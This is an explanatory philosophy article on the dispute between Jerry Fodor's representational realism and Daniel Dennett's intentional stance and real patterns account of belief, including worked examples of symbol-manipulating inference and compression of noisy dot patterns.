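# Fodor's industrial-strength realism and the dispute over whether beliefs are real internal structures

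## What the dispute is about

People ordinarily explain what someone does by citing what she believes and wants. For example, they might say she went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and believed there was one there. Such explanations are often true, and people can give them without looking inside her head. Philosophers of mind disagree about what must be the case inside her for such an explanation to be true.

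Suppose a woman gets off the couch to fetch a beer because she believes there is beer in the fridge. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher who did much to shape cognitive science, held that to have this belief she must have something in her head that stands for there being beer in the fridge, and that this thing must help cause her to get up. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), also an American philosopher, held that she has the belief if treating her as a rational agent who has it makes good sense of what she does and would do, whatever mechanism produces her behaviour.

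Fodor and Dennett both accepted talk of beliefs, but they disagreed about what makes it true, and so about what could show it to be false. If Fodor was right, a neuroscientist who found no internal structures of the required kind would have discovered that nobody believes anything. On Dennett's account, people would still have beliefs despite that finding, as long as they stayed as predictable as they are now.

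### The basic terms

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude someone has when she takes something to be the case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it. Beliefs in this sense include creeds and considered opinions, but also mundane ones, such as that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. The word doesn't suggest doubt here, as it does when someone says "I believe it's on Tuesday" in conversation.

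Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so someone who says "snow is white" and someone who says "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a farmer hopes that it will rain, her neighbour fears that it will, and a visitor believes that it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied. If a woman goes to the fridge for a beer but her roommate has already drunk the last one, her belief that there is beer in the fridge is false. Her desire for a beer will go unsatisfied, but she is not mistaken in having it.

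Folk psychology is what philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs and desires. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treat beliefs and desires as its fundamental posits. The explanations depend on both, since someone who believed there was beer in the fridge but wanted none would stay on the couch. Folk psychology also lets people make predictions they could hardly make in any other way. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the example of a brick thrown at someone. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, though nobody could do so by tracing the light from brick to eye and then the chemical signals from eye to muscle.

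Fodor's view also needs the notion of a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something and can help cause thought and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, the representational theory of mind holds that to believe that Elvis is dead is to stand in the right relation to an inner representation with that content. To regret that he is dead is to stand in a different relation to the same representation. Philosophers often say that a representation goes into a "belief box" when a person believes its content. The box is a metaphor for how the mind uses the representation. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will rely on that representation in planning and inference, unlike someone who only imagines it.

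The *Belief* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the representationalist picture of belief with a reader named Kai, who learns that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days. Kai then mentions the fact while watching a video about molluscs with a ten-year-old daughter. It is natural to say that Kai stored something that later caused the remark. Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote the entry, rejects representationalism himself, but he thinks most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture.

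Kai believed that snails are hermaphrodites throughout the days without a thought of snails. People hold almost all their beliefs in this way, including while they sleep, much as it can be true that Corina runs a six-minute mile when Corina is in bed. A belief of this lasting sort is a standing belief. It becomes occurrent when the thought is actually before the believer's mind. For a representationalist the difference lies between a representation in storage and one that the believer has retrieved and is now using. A strict dispositionalist, for whom believing is a matter of being disposed to act, reason and feel in certain ways, has to describe it differently: the passing thought is a sign of the belief, and not itself a belief at all. (Some writers call standing beliefs "dispositional". A representationalist can use the word too, without becoming a dispositionalist.)

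Much of the common ground between Fodor and Dennett comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief, or a pain, because of its typical causes and effects rather than what it is made of. Similarly, a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. In the case of belief, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing that an action would bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to do it. Schwitzgebel lists both Fodor and Dennett among the philosophers who have pointed to such relations. They could therefore agree on much of what a belief does. Mandelbaum and Ballarini separate the question of whether anything plays the role of belief from the question of what kind of thing plays it, and Fodor and Dennett disagree mainly about the second.

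### Dennett's scale

Dennett thought that beliefs could be real in the way that centres of gravity are, as abstract objects justified by their usefulness in prediction and explanation. He wrote *Real Patterns* against the assumption that there are only two options. Wallace (2024) restates this supposed dilemma in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*: either beliefs are real and must be identifiable with concrete things, such as pieces of neural tissue, or they do not exist and have no place in a science of the mind.

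Dennett set out five positions on whether beliefs are real. At one end is Fodor's industrial-strength Realism, on which beliefs are real only if the pattern that folk psychology dimly picks out also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Next is the "regular strength" realism of the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who tied beliefs to the interpretation of a creature's speech and behaviour, and who differed from Dennett over how far two good interpretations of one person could conflict. Dennett called his own position mild realism. He held that the pattern is really there in what people do, but need not match the structure of any inner mechanism. He assigned "milder-than-mild irrealism" to Richard Rorty, another American, on which observers supply the pattern themselves and nothing in the person they observe corresponds to it. The last position is the eliminative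 materialism of the Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland, who denies that there are beliefs. Dennett set aside whether electrons or abstract objects are ultimately real, and asked whether beliefs are as real as those things.

"Industrial-strength" is Dennett's label; Fodor's own word was "Realism", with a capital R. Dennett, himself a party to the dispute, drew up the scale, put his own view in the middle, and concluded that Fodor's and Churchland's views both go well beyond the evidence. The label has nonetheless stuck, and others have adapted it. In *Industrial grade realism about beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2019) uses "industrial-grade realism" for the view that believing something normally requires a stored representation with that very content, ready for use when needed, and he names Fodor as perhaps its most prominent advocate.

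Four of the five agree that folk psychology works and that its success needs explaining. Dennett at first says that everyone on the spectrum agrees on this, but his later discussion makes Rorty an exception. As Dennett reads him, Rorty might hold that the success is itself an artefact, something that people who use folk psychology assure one another they enjoy. Dennett answers by comparing folk psychology to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. People have made money by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them, whereas anyone who bets on what other people will do, based on those people's beliefs and desires, does far better than chance.

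Churchland agrees with Dennett here. He called folk psychology a "marvelous intellectual achievement", and he expects neuroscience to replace it only because he expects neuroscience to find something better. How reliable the practice is remains rather vague. Dennett relies more on familiar cases than on measurement, and his one rough figure is for chess, where treating the opponent as a rational player usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves but can still leave several open. The disputants have to explain this kind of real but partial success.

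### Three questions in one

The dispute involves at least three separate questions: whether beliefs exist, whether they cause anything, and whether each one matches a distinct structure inside the believer. Someone can say yes to one and no to another, so a single scale from more realism to less is misleading.

Saying that beliefs exist settles little. When Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, Peter Smith took it as obvious that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske took it as obvious that they are real, and each thought he was correcting Dennett. The word "realism" is similarly loose. Fodor used it for a much stronger view than the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does, which counts as a realist anyone who thinks that talk of beliefs is in good standing, including Dennett and most dispositionalists.

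To say that someone went to the fridge *because* she believed there was beer in it is to give a causal explanation, which looks false if the belief had no influence on her movements. Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett was denying that beliefs have any such influence, so he added a long footnote to say that he was not. In it he compares the power of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window to draw a crowd in New York with its power in Tokyo. The sign produces the relevant belief more reliably in one population than in the other, and changes in what it means to passers-by predict the size of the crowd better than changes in its colour or lettering do. Dennett argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power, because varying one thing makes a testable difference to the other. This is a relaxed notion of cause, and a philosopher who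 wants to know which item in the diner's head caused the behaviour will feel that the footnote leaves that question unanswered.

The remaining question is whether each belief matches an inner structure. An extravert is really extraverted, and her extraversion may explain why she talked to everyone at the party. Yet, as Schwitzgebel points out, nobody supposes that she has a box of personality settings in her head with a switch flipped to "E". If belief is like extraversion, beliefs can exist and figure in explanations without each having its own inner structure. Having such a structure is also not enough for belief. A sentence about beer could be stored in someone's brain and never affect a decision or an inference, and Fodor, like everyone else, would not count it as a belief, because it would not do what beliefs do.

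The word "distinct" also matters, because a philosopher can accept that the mind is full of representations and still deny that there is one for each belief. Suppose that people represent their surroundings with something like a map. Moving a mountain north on the map changes both its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis. Someone with such a map has many beliefs about the mountain, but the map is a single structure that underlies all of them.

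Dennett can accept that events in her brain made her get up and still deny that her belief that there is beer in the fridge is a particular thing in her head. Many small processes, none of which is that belief, might together produce exactly the behaviour of someone who has it. A common argument leaves out this possibility when it concludes that her belief must be a particular thing in her head because it caused her to get up and only something in her head could have done that. Fodor thought that Dennett's alternative was a weak explanation of why folk psychology works so well.

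The answers of the main parties look like this:

| | Do beliefs exist? | Are they causes? | Does each match a distinct inner structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | Yes, as inner representations | Yes, in the central cases |
| Dennett | Yes, as patterns | Yes, in the sense that they predict and make a difference | Not necessarily |
| Dispositionalist | Yes, as sets of dispositions | Dispositionalists differ | Not necessarily |
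| Eliminativist | No | No | No, since there are none to match |

The hedge under causation is needed because dispositionalists can disagree about whether beliefs cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, defines dispositionalism as the view that a person believes something when she has the relevant pattern of behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions ("phenomenal" refers to conscious experience, such as a feeling of surprise at an empty fridge). Whether dispositions cause the behaviour that displays them is an old puzzle. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a forerunner of the view, did not think they did, but a dispositionalist need not agree with him.

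The dispute affects what counts as a believer. If believing requires a matching inner structure, behaviour alone cannot settle whether an infant, a dog or a machine has beliefs. If a pattern in behaviour is enough, a sufficiently sophisticated chess program has beliefs, as Dennett accepted. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that the older literature usually credited such machines with beliefs only on a dispositionalist view, or else in a derivative sense. They think large language models challenge that assumption, because these systems may turn out to represent the world richly enough to satisfy representationalists as well.

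Dennett and Churchland hold similar views about the brain, even though the eliminativist's row of noes makes Churchland look like the philosopher furthest from Dennett. Both think that beliefs get their sharp boundaries largely from language. They think the underlying state is complicated and has many dimensions, and that speech projects it into separate words and sentences, which make it look more definite than it is. Dennett even borrows from Churchland the idea that a belief report is an indirect measurement of something spread through the brain and body. Dennett thinks this measurement predicts well enough to justify calling beliefs real, while Churchland expects a better one to replace it. Fodor disagrees with both of them about what is in the head.

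## Fodor: beliefs are inner representations that cause action

Fodor developed his account of belief mainly in two books. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he defended folk psychology against its critics and tried to explain how the code's symbols get their meanings. He wrote that the collapse of folk psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", a passage that Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quoted at the start of *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of *Psychosemantics*.

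Fodor called his position intentional realism. ("Intentional" here means being about something, and has nothing to do with acting on purpose.) In the opening chapter of *Psychosemantics*, which Bermúdez reprinted in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), he counts a psychological theory as endorsing beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

- They are semantically evaluable, which means that their contents make them true or false, or satisfied or frustrated.
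- They have causal powers. They cause behaviour and one another, and events in the environment cause them.
- The generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of them.

Fodor ascribes both content and causal powers to the same state. For example, Hamlet believes that his uncle killed his father. That belief is true because the uncle did kill him, and the same belief causes Hamlet to treat his mother badly.

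The condition about generalisations is loose, which makes Fodor's realism a little weaker than Dennett's label suggests. Fodor expected a good deal of common sense about the mind to be wrong, and he did not list the parts that must survive. When he asked how much of it would have to be true for there to be beliefs, he answered "some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* adds that he later called the everyday standards for telling one belief from another "so vague and pragmatic" that science might have no use for them. But he insisted that a mature psychology will explain behaviour by states with both content and causal powers.

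No science recognises chairs or Picasso prints, but nobody doubts that they exist. Jones and colleagues suggest, on Fodor's behalf, why beliefs might need scientific support when these objects don't: beliefs figure in causal explanations of what people do, and those explanations are false if no respectable science has room for such states.

### The two claims

Fodor's theory of what beliefs are, the representational theory of mind, consists of a claim about attitudes and a claim about thinking. The claim about attitudes, applied to belief, is that for any thinker O and any proposition P:

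For Fodor, an organism O believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation M such that M means that P and O bears relation B to M.

The double arrow means "if and only if". B is the relation that the belief box stands for, and it consists in what typically puts a representation in the box and what that representation then affects. Wanting is a different relation, which the desire box stands for.

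This makes belief a relation among a thinker, a symbol and a proposition. Aydede points out in *Language of Thought Hypothesis* that philosophers had usually included only the thinker and the proposition. But a proposition is an abstract object, and it is hard to see how one could affect what happens in a brain. A symbol can have such effects if it is a physical state of that brain.

The claim about thinking is that a mental process is a causal sequence of occurrences of mental representations. With an arrow for "causes":

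M₁ → M₂ → M₃ …

Someone who thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors" has an inner sentence that means it is going to rain, and this sentence causes a second one, which means she will go indoors.

The "if and only if" is too strong as it stands. Fodor restricted it to core cases in response to examples such as Dennett's, in which a chess program plays as though it believed it should bring its queen out early but contains no symbol with that meaning.

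### How a machine can respect meaning

Fodor had already separated two doctrines in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). One is that attitudes are relations to representations. The other is that mental processes are computations, which depend on the form of a representation and not on what it is about. Combining the two makes it hard to explain why people's thoughts make sense together, since thinking does not depend on meaning.

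Fodor took his answer from formal logic and from Alan Turing's work on computing machines. A symbol has a syntax, which is roughly its shape, meaning what parts it has and in what order. In a real computer, the "shape" is an arrangement of electrical states. Shape can determine what a symbol causes, much as the shape of a key determines which locks it opens. Shape can also correspond to meaning, given the right rules for changing symbols.

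Suppose a woman believes that the beer is either in the fridge or in the cellar. She opens the fridge and finds none. Let F be her inner sentence that the beer is in the fridge, and C her inner sentence that it is in the cellar. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", her belief box now contains two strings:

F ∨ C

¬F

A machine can get from these to C in four steps.

1. Find a string with ∨ in the middle. This turns up F ∨ C.
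2. Copy whatever stands to the left of ∨, and put ¬ in front of the copy. The result is ¬F.
3. Search the box for another string of exactly that shape. There is one.
4. Copy whatever stands to the right of ∨, and add it to the box. The box now contains C, so she believes that the beer is in the cellar.

None of these steps depends on what F and C mean. The machine would do the same with sentences about which of two suspects committed a murder. Yet whenever the two strings it starts from are true, the string it adds is true as well. A table of the possibilities shows why:

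| P | Q | P or Q | not P |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

"P or Q" and "not P" are both true only when P is false and Q is true. So anyone who applies the rule to two true beliefs of these forms will arrive at another true belief.

The result depends on having a good rule. A machine could just as mechanically infer ¬C from F ∨ C and F, and it would be wrong whenever there was beer in both places. Logicians showed that some rules can be applied by shape alone and never lead from truth to falsehood. Turing showed how a machine could apply such rules.

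A machine also cannot have all its rules written inside it as further sentences, because it would then need rules for applying those. Some rules have to be built into how it works. Fodor compares a computer without any built-in rules to a blackboard with the rules chalked on it, because neither would do anything.

Matching shapes can lead to action too. Fodor's example of a folk-psychological generalisation goes like this: if someone wants that P, believes that not-P unless Q, and believes that she can bring it about that Q, then, all else being equal, she tries to bring it about that Q. Let P be that the woman has a beer, and Q that she goes to the fridge. On another evening she believes that there is beer in the fridge and none anywhere else, and infers that she won't have a beer unless she goes there. Her boxes then look like this:

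- Desire box: P
- Belief box: not-P unless Q; I can bring it about that Q

A mechanism compares the string in the desire box with P, the part of the belief that follows "not", and finds that they have the same shape. It then takes Q, the part that follows "unless", finds the same shape in her belief about what she can do, and copies Q into an intention box, whose contents trigger the movements that get her to the fridge. If she had wanted tea, the shapes would not have matched and she would have stayed on the couch. Fodor stresses that the same P and the same Q recur across different states, which allows one generalisation to cover beer, tea and anything else a person might want. The phrase "all else being equal" allows for exceptions, such as an evening when she would rather see the end of the film.

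Fodor admitted that this explains only part of rationality. Logicians have proved that mechanical rules can capture entailment only within limits, and much good reasoning isn't deduction. He had no account of how people make the inferences that produce scientific theories, and he didn't expect one soon.

### The argument from success

So far this shows only how a mind could work. To show that human minds do work this way, Fodor began by pointing out how well folk psychology predicts behavior. In his example, a stranger in Arizona phones him in New York and invites him to lecture, and Fodor says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. Fodor remarks that asking him is by far the best way to predict where his body will be next Thursday, and that physics would be useless for the purpose.

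Critics object that such predictions rest on generalisations which hold only "all else being equal". Someone who says he will be on a flight may be lying, or talking in his sleep. If "all else being equal" just means "unless he doesn't intend to be", then nothing could count against the generalisation, and it is empty. Fodor replies that geology relies on the same kind of generalisation. Geologists hold that a meandering river erodes its outer bank, all else being equal, but it won't if it freezes or somebody builds a dam. They cannot list the exceptions in the vocabulary of geology, since dams and weather are not geological kinds, but nobody thinks the generalisation is empty. This seems right, and it answers the objection unless the critic is willing to give up most of science outside basic physics.

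He also thought that folk psychology has the depth of a real theory. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia wakes in a wood to find her lover Lysander gone and concludes that Demetrius has killed him. She can't be relying on a rule that rivals kill each other, because there is no such rule. She reasons from what a rival would want, through what he would believe stood in his way, to what someone with those beliefs and desires would try to do, so that most of her reasoning concerns things nobody can observe. (She is wrong, because a fairy has interfered. Fodor puts this down to all else not being equal.)

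Folk psychology also has no competitor. Behaviourists hoped to replace it with laws about bodily movements but never found any, because one type of action can consist of very different movements. How a burnt child moves to avoid a fire, for example, depends on where the child and the fire are. Fodor thought that even calling the telephone call an exchange of words brings in psychology, since utterances of the same word need not share any acoustic property. He added that this was why nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation, though engineers have since built them without finding such a property.

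Dennett (1988), in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, accepted that belief talk is successful, as nearly all of Fodor's opponents do. He wanted an argument from the usefulness of belief talk to Fodor's kind of realism, but found only the advice that people don't know how to give up beliefs and desires, so they had better try to hold on to them. Fodor concedes in a note that a theory could be indispensable and still false.

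On a fuller version of the argument, folk psychology explains what people do by inner states that have contents and cause behaviour. It would not predict so well unless those explanations were largely true, so there are such states. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Diane Gall (2014) rejects the first premise. She argues that folk psychology is a practice of making sense of people, not a theory or a forerunner of one, and that its notion of cause is distinct from the physical one. If so, folk psychology contains no hypothesis about inner mechanisms for its success to confirm. Hermia's reasoning is a difficulty for Gall, since it looks like an inference to hidden causes. But a person can infer that someone is jealous without holding any view about what jealousy is in the brain.

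The claim that only true explanations would predict so well has a weakness, because a false explanation could lead to the same prediction. The telephone call is good evidence that something in Fodor lasted until the day of the flight, since otherwise his arrival would be a coincidence. But the stranger's prediction would come true whether what lasted was a sentence in Mentalese meaning that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight or many small changes in his brain, none of them a belief about the flight. Success therefore supports the view that folk psychology tracks something real in people, but it gives rather little support to inner sentences in particular.

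Dennett was nonetheless happy for researchers to try Fodor's theory, because he thought they should try the boldest and simplest theory first. He compared this to early genetics, when biologists treated each of Mendel's genes as if it were an expression in a language of inheritance, written in DNA. They learned a great deal that way, including that the molecular details do not match the classical gene very well. Psychologists could likewise look for beliefs as inner sentences and retreat to a weaker view if the search went badly, though Fodor would consider that retreat a catastrophe.

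### The arguments from reasoning and from psychology

Fodor's better argument starts from how people think. At the end of "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes recalls noticing a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope and a bed clamped to the floor, and then thinking of a snake. He is describing what caused him to think of a snake, but he is also giving Watson an argument that he expects to be convincing. The thoughts that cause someone to believe something are very often good reasons for believing it. More generally, true thoughts tend to lead to other true thoughts. Fodor called this "the most important fact we know about minds" in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

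A theory of mind ought to explain this. The associationists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained trains of thought by links between ideas, as when a rope reminds someone of a snake because the two look alike. Fodor's complaint was that links of this sort give no reason to expect what comes next in the mind to follow logically from what came before. If thoughts are inner sentences and thinking consists of rules that respond to their form, there is such a reason, because many logical relations depend on form. In 1987 he called this the only available theory of mental processes not known to be false. (He had a companion argument, from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.)

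This argument is stronger than the one from success because it concerns the mechanism directly. But it would lose most of its force if something without inner sentences turned out to reason as well as people do. Fodor spent much of his later career arguing that neural networks could not reason this well unless they implemented a system of symbols.

Fodor's other argument was that psychologists already assume representations. In *The Language of Thought* he considered how they explain choice. On the usual model, a person works out what each available action would lead to, ranks the outcomes and picks the action that promises the best one. To do this she must represent actions she hasn't performed and outcomes that may never happen. Fodor argued that theories of perception and learning also require representations. These representations cannot be in English or any other public language, he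 argued, since infants and animals perceive and learn without one. By the time of *Psychosemantics* he thought the point obvious. He wrote "I blush for them" of the philosophers who were not persuaded, and held that the best science is the best guide to what exists.

But not all representations are beliefs. To show how a psychological theory can explain an intelligent ability by means of stupid operations, Fodor imagines a little man in the head who ties one's shoes by reading from a manual. The man telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who has underlings search the visual input for traces of shoelace. Such a theory contains many representations, but hardly any correspond to something the person believes. Fodor did not mind this mismatch. He says physicists vindicate the everyday distinction between solids and liquids, even though their nearest category to the liquids includes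 glass.

Dennett thought the argument went wrong here. He asked which side Fodor would put someone on who accepted inner states with contents and causal powers, but thought them too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate folk psychology. The question is a good one, because Fodor's appeal to psychology could support representations without supporting beliefs. That would happen if the woman's brain represented edges, distances and the likely weight of a bottle, but contained nothing that meant there was beer in the fridge.

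### What makes a symbol mean "horse"

The claim about attitudes contains the words "M means that P", but the rules for manipulating symbols do not explain why M means that P. Fodor wanted an explanation that did not already rely on meaning, so he could not say that a symbol means horse because someone intends to use it for horses.

Fodor started from the idea that an inner symbol gets its meaning from its causes. The symbol HORSE, for example, may mean horse because horses cause it to occur. But on a dark night a cow may also cause it. Anyone would say that the thinker has mistaken a cow for a horse, yet if a symbol means whatever causes it, HORSE means *horse or cow* and she has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a paper Fodor published in 1984. Excluding the cow because it is an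 error would be circular, since an error is a case where the cause doesn't fit the meaning.

Fodor's solution was that one of the two causal links depends on the other. Cows cause HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, a cow in the dark would no longer cause it either. But if better lighting stopped cows from causing it, horses would carry on as before. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. In the encyclopedia's version, HORSE means horse if:

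1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of how the links came about.

The condition about time is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation is not a thought about food. Fodor replied that the bell's effect depends on food only historically. After training, breaking the link between food and salivation would not immediately break the link between the bell and salivation.

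The main objection is that the theory seems circular. An occurrence of HORSE is presumably some neurons firing. Many things could make those neurons fire, so it is unclear why a cow should be able to do it only because horses can. The natural answer is that HORSE means horse and the thinker has mistaken the cow for one. But that answer uses the meaning of HORSE to explain the dependence, which was supposed to explain that meaning.

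Fodor replied to worries of this kind that he had to give a condition for meaning, not explain what keeps it satisfied. The thinker's other beliefs may well help sustain the link between horses and HORSE. Fodor can still state the condition without mentioning what those beliefs are about, because it concerns only which causal links depend on which others.

This avoids circular wording, but leaves open whether any symbol in an actual brain meets the theory's conditions. A well-placed electrode could presumably set off the neurons for HORSE whether or not horses ever did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that if electrodes or drugs can do this for almost any neural event, the requirement that every other link depend on horses will rarely or never hold. Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so this objection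 does not refute him, but it casts doubt on whether he explained how human thoughts get their contents.

Dennett raised a different difficulty, using Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the stuff in its rivers is not H₂O but XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. Most philosophers judge that people there have thoughts about XYZ, and people on Earth about H₂O. Suppose that some XYZ found its way to Earth. It would set off Fodor's symbol WATER just as H₂O does, and its doing so would not depend on H₂O. So on Fodor's theory WATER ought to mean *H₂O or XYZ*, which is not what Fodor says about the case. Frances Egan, in a comment under *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, makes a broader complaint about causal and biological theories of meaning. Whatever relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to momentary stages of cows, and she thinks no available theory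 picks out the cows and excludes the stages.

Twin Earth also challenges the idea that one state has both the content and the causal powers. Someone on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth have identical brain states, so they should behave alike, but their thoughts are about different substances. Fodor concluded that psychology needs a notion of "narrow content", which the doubles share. Narrow content is a rule that determines a thought's ordinary content given the thinker's surroundings. Jones and colleagues reply that narrow content is not true or false by itself, as Fodor says in several places. The states he assigns to scientific psychology then seem to fail his own condition that beliefs be semantically evaluable. He can say that they are evaluable relative to the thinker's surroundings, but Jones and colleagues think that this reinterprets the condition instead of meeting it.

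In Fodor's theory, each basic symbol gets its meaning from its own link to the world, regardless of what other symbols the thinker has. He wanted to avoid meaning holism, the view that the content of a belief depends on what else one believes. Since no two people agree about everything, he feared that holism would leave no two people with a belief in common, and psychology with nothing to generalise about. Jones and colleagues call this version of holism a straw man. A moderate holist can say that two people share a belief when their surrounding beliefs are similar enough.

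Dennett thought Fodor had to accept implausible consequences to avoid holism. A small child may recognise his father and use the word "father" but show no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". A holist can say the child is gradually acquiring the adult concept, but Fodor has to say there is a fact about whether the child already has it, even if nobody could ever find out. Fodor went further and accepted that a creature's entire mental life could consist of the thought that three is a prime number.

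## Dennett: beliefs are patterns that make behaviour predictable

For Dennett, a belief is something an observer ascribes to a system to predict what it will do. He could not accept a mind whose only thought is that three is a prime number, because ascribing that thought alone would not help an observer predict anything. His account starts with how people make such predictions, then turns to what a system must be like for them to succeed.

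### One chess computer, three predictions

Suppose a computer is playing chess and its opponent has just attacked its queen with a pawn. Someone who wants to predict the computer's next move can use any of three methods, which Dennett called stances.

From the physical stance, she predicts what the computer will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. She would need to know the voltage in every transistor and calculate how each one changes until the screen shows a new position. In principle this works for anything, including a water-damaged computer, but nobody could finish the calculation.

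From the design stance, she ignores the electronics and relies on what the machine is built to do. If she has a copy of the program, she can follow its instructions by hand. The program might list the legal moves, look four moves ahead along each, score the positions it reaches and pick the move with the best score. This is much less work, but she has to assume that the hardware is running the program properly.

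From the intentional stance, she ignores the program too. She treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and believes that a pawn is attacking its queen. Such a player would usually move the queen to safety, so she predicts that the computer will. The prediction takes her a few seconds, and the same method would work equally well on a chess computer with a quite different program.

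When two of these predictions conflict, Dennett thought we should trust the one nearer to the physics. If the computer has a loose wire, the observer who knows about the wire will predict better than the one who knows about chess. But her accuracy requires an enormous calculation, and what she learns about this machine's transistors won't help her predict the next machine.

*The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose". Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. What a system ought to believe depends on what it has had a chance to find out. If a woman put a beer in the fridge this morning and her roommate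 drank it while she was out, she ought to believe that it is still there. An observer who ascribes this false belief to her will correctly predict that she goes to the fridge.

The observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, a point that *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) traces to Dennett's writings of 1978. A man who takes an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe it will be sunny and want some shade. His action fits both interpretations, so the observer has to see which one fits the man's other behaviour, such as whether he also puts on a raincoat.

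In 1978 Dennett called doubts about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs "misplaced". His definition of an intentional system required only that people could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. Many readers took him for an instrumentalist, someone who thinks talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction and neither true nor false. *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (Engel, 1995) sets out the usual difficulty with instrumentalism, that it does not explain why the tool works.

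Dennett thought the intentional stance was more than a shortcut for creatures who can't predict behaviour from physics. In a passage that Engel quotes, he imagines Martians who can predict everything from the physical stance. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, or even another broker, would have had the same effect on the stock market. Dennett argues that if the Martians fail to see this, they have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions are correct.

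### What makes a pattern real

To explain what he meant by a real pattern, Dennett printed six frames of dots. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, which line up to form five black bars. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". His program also added random noise to the frames. The reprint of the article in Bedau and Humphreys (2008), *Emergence*, gives noise ratios of 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent for frames A to F. These must be the shares of dots that came out the wrong colour, because no trace of the bars remains in frame F, at 50 per cent.

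Suppose someone sends one of these frames to a friend, who must reproduce it exactly. The sender can list the colour of every dot. This description, the bit map, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits, and it works for any frame, even one with no order in it. For Dennett, the frame contains a real pattern if a shorter description would also work. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will specify it.

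For frame D, the sender could describe the bars and then list the dots that break the pattern. Identifying one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, since 9 bits can distinguish only 512. At 1 per cent noise about nine dots are wrong, so the list takes about 90 bits. Describing the bars might add a few dozen bits, which still leaves the total far below 900.

Listing the exceptions stops saving bits when there is more noise. In frame B, at 10 per cent noise, about 90 dots are wrong, and listing them takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map. If no method were more efficient, frame B and the noisier frames would contain no real pattern. Yet Dennett counts bar code as a pattern in frames A to E.

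His definition allows any shorter description, though, and there are better codes. A list puts the wrong dots in some order, which the friend doesn't need. Nine dots can stand in 362,880 different orders, and choosing one of these wastes about 18 of the 90 bits. In general, if a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits for the corrections, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

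H(*p*) is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the friend is about each dot once she knows about the bars and the noise level. At 25 per cent it is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.811, and 900 times this is 730. The two methods compare as follows:

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
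| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

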